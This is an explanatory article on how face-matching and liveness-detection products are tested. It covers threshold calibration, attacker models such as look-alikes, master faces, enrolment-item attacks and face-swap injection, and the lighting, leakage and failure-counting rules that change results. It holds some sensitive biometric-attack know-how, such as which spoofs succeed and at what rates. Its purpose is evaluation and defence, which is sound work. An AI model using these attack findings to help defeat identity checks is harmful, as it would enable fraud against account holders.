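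$$P(\text{impostor} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{q\,a}{q\,a + (1-q)\,g}$$

Suppose Azure's service, at its default threshold of 0.5, receives a million claims, of which 1,000 are false, and accepts 95% of rightful users. If the 1,000 impostors all use their own faces, the expected number of wrong acceptances is 0.01, or about one in 95 million accepted claims. If they all hold up good photographs of the rightful users, and the service has no PAD and accepts 90% of the photographs, 900 impostors get in, or about one in 1,055 accepted claims. The threshold and the FMR are the same in both cases, and neither share of wrong acceptances is close to 50%, even though the threshold is 0.5.

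### Studies that compared products at unequal settings

Raising a threshold cannot increase the number of attacks that a matcher accepts. So if the product with the stricter setting accepted more attacks, aligning the two settings would not change the ranking and could widen the gap. If the product with the looser setting accepted more, aligning them could reverse the ranking.

In the wax-figure study, Jia and colleagues ran VeriLook at a false match rate (FMR) a hundred times higher than Face++'s, yet Face++ accepted more of the figures. Face++ would still have accepted more if both had run at the same FMR, unless the pictures that VeriLook failed to process explain the gap. The researchers ran the third matcher, the open-source OpenFace, at a distance threshold of 0.99 but give no FMR for it, so its result can't be ranked against the other two.

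In *ReFace*, Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022) sent 1,000 pairs of pictures to Amazon and Azure, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. They describe 0.5 as the default threshold for both services, which is correct for Azure. Amazon documents a default of 80 out of 100, so the Amazon test ran either at 50 or at the real default, mislabeled as 0.5.

On ordinary pictures, Amazon recognised 91.0% of the same-person pairs and Azure 83.0%. Their overall accuracies were 95.5% and 91.0%. Half the pairs showed two different people, so these figures imply that Amazon accepted none of the 500 different-person pairs and Azure accepted 5. Amazon made fewer errors of both kinds, so its lead in this sample doesn't come from a lenient threshold, though 5 errors in 500 is weak evidence.

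Those 5 errors give an error rate of 1%, a thousand times the rate Microsoft states for a threshold of 0.5. Wrongly labelled pictures could be part of the reason, and so could the choice of model. Azure uses its oldest recognition model unless the customer asks for a newer one, while Microsoft's stated rates are for recognition_03.

The study mainly tested evasion, using digital alterations meant to stop the services from recognising somebody. A loose threshold helps a service resist evasion because the attacker has to push the score further down. Amazon still recognised 30.2% of the same-person pairs and Azure 2.1%. If Amazon was running at a threshold of 50, some of its resistance may be due to that low setting, and it might have recognised fewer people at the 95 that AWS suggests for identity checks.

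### Setting the threshold on strangers first

A fair comparison starts with a target FMR, say 1 in 10,000, that is the same for every product. The tester collects pairs of pictures that resemble the ones the service will receive, some of the same person and some of two different people, and runs the pairs of strangers through each matcher. With $N$ stranger scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and a target $f$, the threshold is the lowest $t$ for which

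$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} H(s_j - t) \le f$$

where $H$ counts scores at or above the threshold, as in the APCER formula. With 200,000 stranger pairs and a target of 1 in 10,000, at most 20 may score at or above $t$.

Next, the tester runs the same-person pairs and reports the share that score below $t$. For a service with one attempt per transaction and no PAD, that share is the FRR, provided every picture is usable. The tester runs the attacks only after this step, at the same $t$. A tester who adjusts the threshold after seeing the attack scores can always find a setting that stops every attack in the collection, but that result is little evidence that the service would stop the next attack. Reporting the FRR matters because a matcher can also reach a low attack rate by rejecting genuine customers.

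Some products don't return all the scores that testers need for calibration. By default, Amazon returns similarity scores only for faces that reach 80, so a tester has to lower that setting to see how strangers score. Face Check accepts thresholds only from 50 to 100, with a default of 70, and returns no score when a person fails. An outside tester would therefore have to repeat the test at a series of thresholds and count the passes.

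AWS, Microsoft and Face++ all tell customers to calibrate on their own data. AWS suggests trying higher and lower thresholds "until satisfied", which may suit a single customer but doesn't give different testers a common threshold.

A service with PAD has a second threshold to set and report. Amazon's liveness check returns its own score from 0 to 100, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* suggests a threshold of 50 or 60 against presentation attacks and 80 or 90 against sophisticated injection attacks. At a threshold of 50, the check rejected all 900 attacks in one iBeta test and all 750 in another. A threshold of 80 would also reject those attacks, but it might reject some of the real users, all of whom passed at 50.

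### A worked comparison

Two hypothetical vendors sell face matchers without presentation attack detection (PAD). Vendor A scores comparisons from 0 to 100 with a default threshold of 80, and Vendor B scores them from 0 to 1 with a default of 0.50. A tester runs 200,000 stranger pairs, 2,000 same-person pairs and 400 paper prints through each matcher, with one attempt per identity claim.

| Vendor and threshold | Strangers accepted | Rightful users rejected | Prints accepted |
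|---|---|---|---|
| A at 80 (default) | 400 (0.2%) | 20 (1%) | 240 (60%) |
| B at 0.50 (default) | 2 (0.001%) | 120 (6%) | 180 (45%) |
| A at 88 | 20 (0.01%) | 60 (3%) | 120 (30%) |
| B at 0.42 | 20 (0.01%) | 50 (2.5%) | 232 (58%) |

At the default thresholds, Vendor B looks safer, accepting 45% of prints against Vendor A's 60%. But Vendor B's default is stricter. It accepts one two-hundredth as many strangers as Vendor A's and rejects 6% of rightful users. When the tester sets both to an FMR of 0.01%, Vendor A accepts 30% of prints and Vendor B 58%. Vendor A then rejects 3% of rightful users against Vendor B's 2.5%, a difference too small to explain the gap. Loosening Vendor A's threshold until it also rejected 2.5% would raise its print acceptance rate, but to no more than the 60% at its default. The table therefore doesn't settle which vendor would accept fewer prints at equal FRR, though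 a run at that setting would.

Which vendor does better can also depend on the target FMR. At 0.001%, Vendor A would accept at most 30% of prints and Vendor B accepts 45%, so A still does better. At 0.2%, Vendor A accepts 60% and Vendor B at least 58%, so either could do better. A tester should therefore choose the target based on what the customer needs, before seeing any attack results, or report results at several targets.

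### Why a customer may not get the vendor's FMR

A vendor's FMR is an average over the stranger pairs in its own collection. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of those pairs, then

$$\text{FMR} = \sum_g w_g \,\text{FMR}_g$$

Two strangers of the same sex, similar age and similar background usually look more alike than two people drawn at random. If a tenth of a vendor's pairs were alike in this way and produced all the false matches, a stated FMR of 1 in 100,000 would be 1 in 10,000 among similar people. A bank whose customers mostly come from one country, or whose impostors pick victims who look like them, will have an FMR closer to the second figure. Microsoft also warns that twins and other family members are difficult to tell apart.

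The camera also affects the scores. AWS gives the example of two customers who both enrol people with passport-style pictures, but one then takes selfies on smartphones in good light, while the other uses a camera above a doorway that produces darker, blurrier images. AWS expects their error rates to differ even if both deploy the matcher perfectly. Age also makes a difference, and Microsoft says it has not heavily tested Azure Face on people under 18 or over 65.

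Some vendors adjust the threshold by market. *Face Comparison Threshold*, from the identity company Advance.AI, lists a default of 70, with 55 for Nigeria and 64 for Bangladesh, to balance the pass rate against false rejections. If both rightful users and strangers score lower on pictures from Nigeria, 55 there may produce the same FMR as 70 elsewhere. If only rightful users score lower, perhaps because document portraits are poor, 55 admits more strangers and more photographs of customers. Advance.AI gives no FMR for these thresholds, so a Nigerian bank would have to measure its own, and measure it again after a change of model or camera, as Face++ advises.

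## Which attacker does a test assume?

An attack rate means little unless the tester states what kind of attacker the test assumed. A thief with a stack of stolen identity cards has a better chance of being accepted than a random stranger, because the thief can pick the card whose portrait looks most like them. An attacker with a good photograph of the customer doesn't need to resemble the customer.

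A full description of the assumed attacker covers seven points. The attacker's goal may be to get into one particular account, to get into any account, or to go unrecognised. They may have a video of the victim, a small photo or nothing. The tester should also state how much time and skill the attacker has, what they know about the product, whether they took part in enrolment (the creation of the reference picture), whether they control the phone or only stand in front of it, and how many tries they get.

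ISO/IEC groups some of these points under the term attack potential. The European BEAT project broke attack potential down into six factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to the product, equipment, and access to the victim's face. BEAT scores them once for working out an attack and again for carrying it out, because an attack that took an expert a month to develop may take a beginner ten minutes to repeat. The FIDO Alliance adapted the scheme but dropped that distinction. Its test of selfie checks makes these assumptions:

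| Point | Assumption in the FIDO test |
|---|---|
| Goal | To pass as one particular enrolled volunteer |
| Victim's picture | Yes, from a social media photo up to a video |
| Time and skill | Up to a week, up to "proficient" |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information, plus a copy to practise on |
| Part in enrolment | None |
| Control of the device | None |
| Tries | Ten transactions per attack item |

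The FIDO Alliance assumes the attacker has easy access to the product because anyone can buy a sample. The laboratory does more than a casual buyer would, since it must tailor four of its eight harder attack species to the technology under test. It also checks the quality of every item, for instance by trying it on another system without PAD, so the attacker in a FIDO test always has a usable likeness, which many real fraudsters won't have. The vendor has an advantage too, because the laboratory must send it the recipes and materials well before the test, so no attack comes as a surprise.

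### Levels A, B and C

The FIDO Alliance sorts attacks into three levels by the effort they take.

| Level | Time | Skill | Source of the likeness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day | Layman | Photo from social media | Printed photo, photo on a phone, cheap deepfake from one photo |
| B | Under a week | Proficient | Video or high-quality photo | Paper mask, video on a screen, cheap deepfake from several pictures |
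| C | Over a week | Expert | High-quality photo and 3D information | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face, sophisticated deepfake |

An attack's level is the highest that any of its factors reaches. If a layman plays a video of the customer on a tablet, the attack is at level B, because videos of a particular person are harder to get than photos.

The laboratory tests six species from level A and eight from level B. The FIDO Alliance defines level C but does not test it, so a FIDO result provides no evidence about silicone masks. "Level C" results from other testers need the same scrutiny as any attack rate, because the label covers both a mask on a stand and a mask worn by a moving person.

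The FIDO Alliance also expects to lower an attack's level as knowledge of it spreads. For example, its document rates a deepfake that animates a single photograph as level A if the attacker uses a cheap, widely available tool, but as level C if the technique is sophisticated. A level B pass from several years ago may therefore cover different attacks from one awarded today.

### Strangers and look-alikes

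The weakest attacker in any test is the zero-effort impostor. In the FIDO test, the software pairs up the volunteers, most of whom look nothing alike, so the impostor doesn't choose a victim.

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security measured how much it helps an attacker to choose a demographically similar victim. Its Remote Identity Validation Rally tested how well 16 commercial systems matched selfies to identity documents, using 1,632 volunteers and three smartphone models. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, the median system's false match rate (FMR) was about 11 times higher for demographically similar pairs than for random ones. At that ratio, an FMR of 1 in 10,000 for random pairs would correspond to about 1 in 900 for similar pairs.

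Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that only seven of the 16 systems kept the false match rate (FMR) acceptable for similar pairs. The article misleadingly calls these comparisons "spoof attempts", even though the impostors used their own faces. One system, from Paravision, met the strictest goal, an FMR below 0.01% for similar pairs. Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02%, although its overall FMR was below 0.01%.

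Paravision also reported rejecting fewer than 0.08% of genuine pairs, so it apparently achieved its low rate without turning away many rightful users. Three other systems in the rally rejected more than half of the genuine pairs.

Matchers accept look-alikes much more often than people who are only demographically similar. *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (2022) cites an earlier test on 400 pairs of unrelated look-alikes from the web. The matchers accepted about 30% of the pairs, at a setting that accepted 0.1% of random strangers. The pairs were chosen for their resemblance, so 30% is closer to a worst case than to what a typical thief could expect. The matchers are also several years old.

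Identical twins are an even harder case, and the FIDO Alliance excludes them from both its matching and its attack tests. NIST studied them separately in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022). A bank that worries about fraud within families can't rely on an ordinary FAR.

These impostors all show their own faces, so only a better matcher, a stricter threshold or a check that doesn't use the face can stop them.

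### An attacker with no picture of the victim

Levels A to C all assume that the attacker has a likeness of the victim. Researchers have also proposed an attack that does not need one. It uses "master faces", artificial faces that a matcher scores as similar to unusually many people, in the hope that one will match a stranger's account. Later studies found that master faces worked no better than random faces against modern matchers.

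*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the victim, the stored template or the threshold, and learns only whether each try succeeded. It changes one assumption by letting the attacker know which company's matcher the target uses, which is often public, and buy access to the same one. The paper puts the cost of that access at about $100.

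They tested this attacker against open-source matchers and the face comparison service in Amazon Rekognition. They first set each match threshold using pairs of photos of different people, then counted how many people in two public photo collections matched at least one of the attacker's faces. The table gives the results for Amazon, as a range where the two collections gave different results.

| FMR | Tries | Random faces | Master faces | Increase |
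|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 0.049–0.055% | 0.143–0.158% | 2.9 times |
| 0.01% | 30 | 0.29–0.33% | 0.82–1.04% | 2.8–3.1 times |
| 0.001% | 5 | 0.007–0.008% | 0.014–0.046% | 1.75–6.6 times |
| 0.001% | 30 | 0.041–0.045% | 0.11–0.15% | 2.8–3.4 times |

The paper's headline figure of 9.5 times comes from an open-source matcher, at five tries and an FMR of 0.001%. The largest increase for Amazon was 6.57 times, under the same conditions. Both figures depend on very few matches. One of the collections had 10,572 people, so the 0.014% in the table is one or two people. The results at an FMR of 0.01% are steadier and suggest that this attacker roughly triples their chances against Amazon.

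The study also shows how much access to the matcher helped. With 30 tries at an FMR of 0.01%, on one collection, random faces matched 0.29% of people, master faces prepared on a different matcher matched 0.47%, and those prepared with access to Amazon's matcher matched 0.82%. With five tries the advantage was unclear, because faces prepared on the other matcher did slightly worse than random ones on one collection and better than those prepared with access to Amazon's on the other.

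Paik and colleagues compared digital pictures directly, without using a camera or PAD or attacking a live service, so their figures are match rates, not IAPARs. In practice the attacker would have to show an artificial face to a camera, where PAD could detect it. They also compared their attacker only with random faces. The median system in the US rally had an 11-fold increase for demographically similar pairs, so an impostor who picks a similar victim might do better than one with master faces. The two tests used different systems and pictures, so they can't show which attacker would do better.

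For a single account the danger is small, about 1% even after 30 tries. It grows quickly if any account will do. If the attacker's faces match a share $\rho$ of people, and a door system compares each visitor with $N$ enrolled employees, the chance of at least one match is

$$1 - (1 - \rho)^N$$

In a test of five master faces against Amazon's matcher, the chance that at least one matched a given person ($\rho$) was 0.143% on one collection. At a door with 1,000 enrolled employees, that gives an attacker a 76% chance of getting in. Five random faces would have a 39% chance at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, so that rate is clearly too loose for such a door even without an expert attacker.

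### An attacker who takes part in enrolment

All the rates so far are for attacks on honestly enrolled reference pictures. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which an insider, somebody entitled to register their own face, enrols while wearing a particular item. Other people can then pass as the insider by wearing the same item.

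The insider doesn't need to look like the attackers or know who they are. Earlier attacks on enrolment needed pictures of everyone who would later use the account, and one of these attacks failed almost completely once there were ten such people.

Chen and colleagues tested six face recognition models, five commercial services and three internet-connected devices. They report success rates of up to 100%, including on devices with liveness detection. These are the highest rates across all settings, so they show that such an attack can succeed every time in at least one setting, but not how often it works against a typical product. The researchers reported their findings to the affected vendors.

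The risk depends on how a service gets its reference. A university or office that lets people register or update their own picture is exposed to dishonest members. A bank that reads the portrait from a passport chip is much less exposed, because the user supplies no new picture, though the risk returns if the portrait in the document has been altered. A FIDO test can't detect the weakness in either case, because every volunteer enrols honestly, so a low IAPAR applies only to attacks on a good reference.

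### An attacker who controls the device

An attacker who controls the phone or computer can mount an injection attack. Presentation attack tests don't cover injection attacks, but some services defend against both these and replayed videos by asking the user to turn their head, smile or cover part of their face. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts against software that swaps a face in live video in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*.

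Six volunteers each completed six genuine sessions and 12 attack sessions. In the attack sessions, one of two publicly available programs replaced the volunteer's face with someone else's, and a virtual camera fed the result to the researchers' own verification system. The system gave its prompts in random order, with a time limit. It accepted 2 of the 72 attacks, an APCER of 2.8%, and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions, a BPCER of 11.1%.

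The prompts improved detection overall. The researchers measured how well an existing deepfake detector separated attacks from genuine sessions, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.878 while the user held still and averaged 0.988 over the prompted movements. However, changes of expression brought no clear improvement, and covering part of the face made detection worse against one of the two programs, with an AUC of 0.840 compared with 0.910 for holding still.

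Attack sessions also took longer to satisfy the prompts. The median times were 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two programs, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users. Some of that delay comes from the software and the virtual camera, so a faster computer might reduce it.

Several choices in the design limit what a buyer can conclude from the 2.8%. The researchers excluded sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were, so both error rates cover only completed sessions. The volunteers all came from one broad ethnic group. The system was a research prototype that checked whether a face was real without comparing it with a customer's reference, so the study has no IAPAR. The result is useful mainly as a reason to retest prompts whenever attackers' tools change.

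### Five tries instead of one

An IAPAR usually gives the chance of success in one transaction, but a real attacker can try again. If each transaction succeeds with chance $p$ and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ transactions is

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each transaction has an independent 1% chance of accepting an attack, an attacker with five transactions has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once. The FIDO Alliance requires selfie checks to stop a user after five transactions, though it advises laboratories to switch that limit off during a test. To certify a system, it allows an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) of up to 7% for each species of attack instrument. At 7%, an attacker with five transactions would succeed at least once 30% of the time.

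That figure is probably too high for somebody who keeps presenting one mask, because the mask has the same flaws every time. If its proportions are wrong, the matcher will tend to reject it on every try, and if it gets past PAD once, it will probably do so again. Every try also uses the same reference picture and camera.

The FIDO test shows how much this can matter. For each species the laboratory makes 15 items, one per volunteer, and presents each of them in ten transactions. Suppose 10 of the 150 transactions with paper masks succeed, an IAPAR of 6.7%. The average chance of success over five transactions depends on which masks succeeded, if each mask's chance stays the same from one transaction to the next:

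| How the 10 successes fall | Success within five transactions |
|---|---|
| One mask succeeds every time | 6.7% |
| Two masks succeed half the time | 12.9% |
| Ten masks succeed once in ten | 27.3% |
| All 15 masks are equally likely to succeed | 29.2% |

The last row shows the formula's result. Differences between masks can only lower it, because a second try doesn't help a mask that always works or one that never works. A buyer who sees only the 6.7% can't tell which of these cases applies. Reporting how many masks succeeded at least once would narrow the possibilities considerably.

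An attacker who learns from refusals might hold the mask at another angle or find better light, raising the chance of acceptance with each try. Their overall chance can then exceed the formula's result. The FIDO Alliance asks testers to vary their presentations naturally over the ten transactions, which captures some of this effect, but it does not ask them to improve on earlier attempts.

Changing the face or the victim also makes tries more independent. In the master face study, five different random faces at an FMR of 0.01% matched 0.049% to 0.055% of people, about five times the rate for one face. A limit on tries per account doesn't stop an attacker from moving to another account. If an attacker has a 1% chance on each of 100 accounts and the results are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is 63%.

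### From one attacker to another

A weak attacker's success rate is a minimum for any stronger attacker who can do everything the weak one can. If a layman with a printed photo gets in 17% of the time, an expert with a workshop can do at least as well, because the expert can print photos too. But a service that stops every level A attack may still accept paper masks.

A service that stops difficult attacks may still accept easy ones. At the same stated FMR, VeriLook accepted no silicone masks but every good print. The levels rank attacks by effort, which is a poor guide to whether they succeed. This is a good reason for the FIDO Alliance to test level A species alongside level B instead of treating a level B pass as covering both.

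Other attackers can't be ranked. A look-alike needs no picture of the target and isn't stopped by PAD, while someone with a photograph needs no resemblance to the target but has to get past PAD. A strong result against one is almost no evidence of performance against the other, and products can differ widely on both. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports a wide spread between vendors in the US rally's separate attack tests. Neither kind of result covers an insider at enrolment or an attacker who controls the phone.

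A real attacker will use whichever available method works best, so the relevant figure for a buyer is the highest acceptance rate among the attacks a likely fraudster could manage, not the average. For selfie checks, the FIDO Alliance limits the rate to 7% for each type of attack and 4% for all attacks together. The 4% limit describes an attacker who picks a type at random, which someone who can practise on a copy of the product first has no reason to do.

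## Which test conditions change the result?

Even with the threshold and the attacker fixed, a test result depends on the room, the phones, the volunteers and the rule for counting pictures that the software never processes. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured some of these effects on commercial products in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. One vendor's PAD flagged none of the real faces it processed as attacks under office lighting, but 66% of them in near darkness on one of the phones. The team works at a laboratory of the American contractor SAIC and at the US Department of Homeland Security, which paid for the study.

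### Technology, scenario and operational tests

Howard and colleagues sort biometric tests into three kinds. In a technology test, the tester runs the software over a fixed collection of pictures, often gathered in advance. In a scenario test, volunteers use the product in a setting that imitates the real one. An operational test measures the product where customers use it.

The NIST test of 82 PAD algorithms was a technology test, run on stored pictures. Ngan and colleagues chose that design because every algorithm gets the same pictures and the tester can repeat the run exactly, on a scale that would be very expensive with live volunteers. The design is less realistic, because the people in the pictures faced a fixed camera with a neutral expression and nobody used an app. The results also changed when NIST cropped the pictures or used video instead of stills. A technology test can't cover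 a product that asks the user to turn their head or flashes coloured lights at them, because a stored picture can't respond.

The FIDO Alliance requires a scenario test, which runs the whole product from camera to decision. The volunteers know the product, may practise first, want to succeed, and complete ten transactions in a short time under varied lighting, poses and expressions. A customer opening an account at home has usually never seen the app, so the bank's false rejection rate (FRR) will probably be higher than the test's. The test may also leave out environments that only make the product reject more genuine users.

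The Department of Homeland Security used both designs in 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, it ran a technology test on passive PAD, which judges a picture without asking the user to do anything, and a scenario test with new samples on active PAD, which needs the user's cooperation. Any difference between the two groups' error rates could come from the products or from the tests.

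Operational tests are the most realistic and the hardest to interpret. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) cites a US government study of five identity services, which Howard and colleagues class as operational. The median service accepted only 85% of genuine users. That figure covers the entire check, including the identity document, so it doesn't show how many refusals PAD caused.

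Attack acceptance is harder to measure in operational testing. A bank knows how many selfies its service accepted, but not how many came from undetected impostors, so it can't compute an IAPAR from its own records. To get one, a tester would have to present known attacks to the live service with the operator's permission.

### Nine products, three phones and a dark room

In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies for Howard and colleagues on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. About half took pictures in an enclosure at two light levels, office light (600 to 650 lux) and low light (0 to 20 lux). A staff member guided each volunteer, checked the picture and asked for another if necessary.

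All the volunteers also used an app that took the picture automatically, without help from staff. It checked only that the face was centred and about the right size. The researchers collected one picture per volunteer for each phone and condition, and ran them through nine passive PAD products from nine vendors. Eight of the products were in commercial use. The vendors had configured them to flag about 1% of real faces.

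The researchers took each product's BPCER on its worst phone and compared it with a limit of 3%.

| Product | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Share under 3% | 78% | 44% | 11% |

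There are only nine products, so each accounts for 11 percentage points in the bottom row. The figures of 78%, 44% and 11% represent seven, four and one products. Only G met the limit in every condition. The worst-phone rule is also strict. In low light, A flagged 5% of faces on the iPhone but 1% or fewer on the other two phones.

Results for some vendors depended heavily on the phone. In the same dark enclosure, Product C flagged 66% on the iPhone and 4% on the Samsung. A buyer who tested C only on a Samsung would have seen a mild problem.

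To separate these effects, Howard and colleagues fitted a model to the error counts. For product $j$ on phone $k$ in condition $s$, with $p$ the chance of flagging a real face,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + v_j + v_{jk} + \beta_s$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the level for a typical product in office light, $v_j$ adjusts for the product, $v_{jk}$ adjusts for the phone within that product, and $\beta_s$ is the effect of the condition. The estimates of $\beta_s$ are 1.40 for low light and 0.70 for automatic capture, so low light multiplies the odds of an error by about four and automatic capture by about two. A typical product that flags 1.4% of faces in office light would flag 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

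The raw average in office light was higher, about 4%, but would be about 0.6% without product B. B flagged between 25% and 44% of faces in good light, depending on the phone, although its vendor had aimed for 1%. Perhaps B works best with pictures from its vendor's own capture software, which the researchers didn't use. If so, the result matters to anyone who plans to send B pictures from another app, but it may not apply to B as its vendor sells it.

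The low-light result is easier to interpret than the result for automatic capture, because the staff, the enclosure and the procedure stayed the same in low light. Automatic capture removed the staff, but it also came with warmer light from a different angle, a larger group of volunteers and different cropping on the iPhone and the Android phones. Because these conditions changed together, the results don't show how much of the increase in errors came from removing the staff. Howard and colleagues attribute the increase to the workflow as a whole.

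The products judged stored pictures one at a time, and no volunteer got a message to find better light and try again, so the 66% isn't a false reject rate. A live service that gives that advice might end up rejecting far fewer people, if they follow it.

### Why a test without attacks matters for security

Howard and colleagues presented no attacks, so they can't report an APCER, and a product could do well in their table by passing everything. Their security argument depends on how the operator responds when real customers are rejected. Real customers vastly outnumber attackers, so a bank whose service turns away many people in the evening will hear about it quickly and may loosen PAD to reject fewer of them. The looser setting then applies to attackers too, at any time of day.

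Suppose a presentation attack detector (PAD) gives each picture a score, where higher means more suspicious. Real faces average 0 in office light and 0.6 in low light, while attacks average 4 in either light. The scores in each of these three groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Real faces flagged, office light | Real faces flagged, low light | Attacks missed |
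|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33, set in office light | 1% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| 2.93, loosened for low light | 0.2% | 1% | 14.1% |

When the operator loosens the threshold to bring the error rate for evening customers back to 1%, the service misses three times as many attacks. The increase would be smaller for a PAD system that separates real faces from attacks more widely. A system whose scores barely change in the dark would not need a looser threshold, which is why Howard and colleagues want buyers to look for robust products.

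Vendors sometimes recommend adjusting the threshold for lighting. Amazon's liveness check flashes coloured lights from the phone's screen and analyses their reflection on the face, and bright sunlight can wash the reflection out. AWS suggests a threshold of 80 or 90 in good indoor light but 50 or 60 outdoors, to avoid rejecting genuine users. The lower threshold may still be adequate against the types of fake that iBeta presented, but it reduces protection against injection attacks.

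An attacker can also choose the lighting and the phone. Howard and colleagues didn't test whether a print or a screen passes more easily in the dark. If either does, an attack rate measured in a well-lit laboratory would be too low for an attacker who darkens the room. A careful test would then present every species under each condition that the service allows.

### Pictures that the vendor has already seen

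Researchers have published collections of presentation attacks since at least 2010 so that others can train and compare PAD methods. Vendors can also train on these collections, so a product tested on one of them may do well because it has learned those particular pictures. Howard and colleagues give this data leakage as the reason public collections are of limited use for judging commercial systems.

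Leakage can occur even when the training and test sets share no files. A presentation attack detection (PAD) system may learn the look of one camera, room or printer, and it would then classify other pictures from that source more easily than an attack from an unfamiliar source.

If a product misses 1% of attacks from a collection it trained on and 15% of new ones, a test set that takes three quarters of its attacks from that collection gives an APCER of 4.5%. The 15% rate is the relevant one, because a real attacker's print is always new to the product, but it can't be seen from the combined figure.

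Testers can avoid leakage by collecting new pictures, as Howard and colleagues did, or by sequestering a collection (keeping it where no vendor can access it). NIST ran the algorithms on its own computers and planned to keep all its attack types secret to discourage vendors from tuning for them. It later named only the types that several vendors already detected well. The secrecy was limited because all the types were documented publicly and each vendor could submit two algorithms, using the report card on the first to improve the second.

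SAIC also recommends testing on sequestered data rather than relying on vendors' own tests, which may reuse training data. SAIC sells testing, so it has an interest in recommending this, but the argument holds regardless.

Uploading a sequestered image collection to a hosted service exposes it to the vendor. AWS lets customers opt out of having their content used for training, but a tester who overlooks that setting may give the vendor material to train on, which would make the next test with the same pictures less informative.

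### When the software returns no answer

Sometimes a service neither accepts nor rejects an attempt. The camera app may fail to find a face, or PAD may crash. Testers have to decide how to count these failures.

The FIDO Alliance counts a failed capture of an attack as a transaction but not as an error, which lowers IAPAR. If a product doesn't respond to a certain material, the tester may stop after three items and record 0%. Howard and colleagues counted every non-response to a real face as an error, which raises BPCER. Both rules treat a non-response as a refusal of entry, which is correct for an attacker but an error for a customer. The FIDO Alliance's version of FRR follows the same policy. According to Biometric Update, the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 test also counted non-responses towards BPCER but not APCER.

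Other testers leave failures out of the calculation, which can decide whether a product passes. Suppose a tester makes 150 transactions with paper masks. The service accepts 9, rejects 51 and gets no usable picture in the other 90. The tester then submits 300 real selfies. PAD flags 6 of them and returns no answer for 9.

| Test | Failures counted as refusals | Failures left out |
|---|---|---|
| Paper masks accepted (IAPAR) | 9 / 150 = 6% | 9 / 60 = 15% |
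| Real faces refused (BPCER) | 15 / 300 = 5% | 6 / 291 = 2.1% |

The service behaved identically in every case, but it passes the FIDO Alliance's limit of 7% per species only with the left-hand figure, and the 3% limit for real faces only with the right-hand one.

Counting failures as refusals is the better rule for a bank that refuses access when the software returns nothing. If the bank's app instead sends the customer to a weaker check after a timeout, such as a PIN, the 90 failures would each give an attacker a chance to pass that check. The 6% also assumes that the failures would recur. If they happened because the masks reflected a ceiling lamp, an attacker in another room might get a usable picture every time. If the software accepted those pictures at the same rate as the usable ones in the test, 15% of the attacks would succeed. A report that gives the number of failures alongside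 the rate lets a reader check both figures.

### What is different about a hosted service

An online face recognition service runs on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can replace the model while the customer's app stays the same. When a company buys a door lock with face recognition, a laboratory can test the same type of lock.

Amazon's liveness check has changed since its published laboratory tests, which AWS reports in a service card for the release current in November 2023. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness launches accuracy improvements and new challenge setting* (2025) describes a later update that improved accuracy. The update probably made the service better overall, but it could have made it worse against a particular attack species, and a threshold calibrated on the old version may no longer give the same error rates. AWS announced this update, but customers may never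 hear of smaller ones.

Customers may not be able to stay on the version a laboratory tested. AWS regularly updates the software that customers build into their apps and warns that it may block requests from old versions. It tells customers to keep testing for drift, meaning changes in the selfie videos they send. SAIC adds that changes after deployment can unintentionally degrade performance.

The customer's app changes the result too. The 2025 update added a faster check that saves three seconds by leaving out the coloured lights, and it lets people use the phone's rear camera. AWS's *Face Liveness Shared Responsibility Model* still recommends the version with lights as more accurate. Both versions have the same product name, but a laboratory result for one isn't evidence about the other. The customer also sets the threshold, secures the device and makes sure the person who passed the check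 is the person logged in. AWS advises adding checks such as a one-time code or the user's approximate location. A code could stop an attacker whose mask fools the liveness check, which would lower the IAPAR of the whole app without changing the APCER of its PAD.

The FIDO Alliance requires vendors of software that runs with ordinary phones to submit it in a container, a sealed package that a laboratory can run by itself, so that the software can't change during the test. The laboratory has sole access during the test, and the vendor may not keep the test pictures, which prevents leakage. However, the result applies to the version in the container, and the live service may already be running a newer one. An outside researcher who tests the live service measures what customers get that week, but usually can't tell which model produced the answers or whether it changed during the test.

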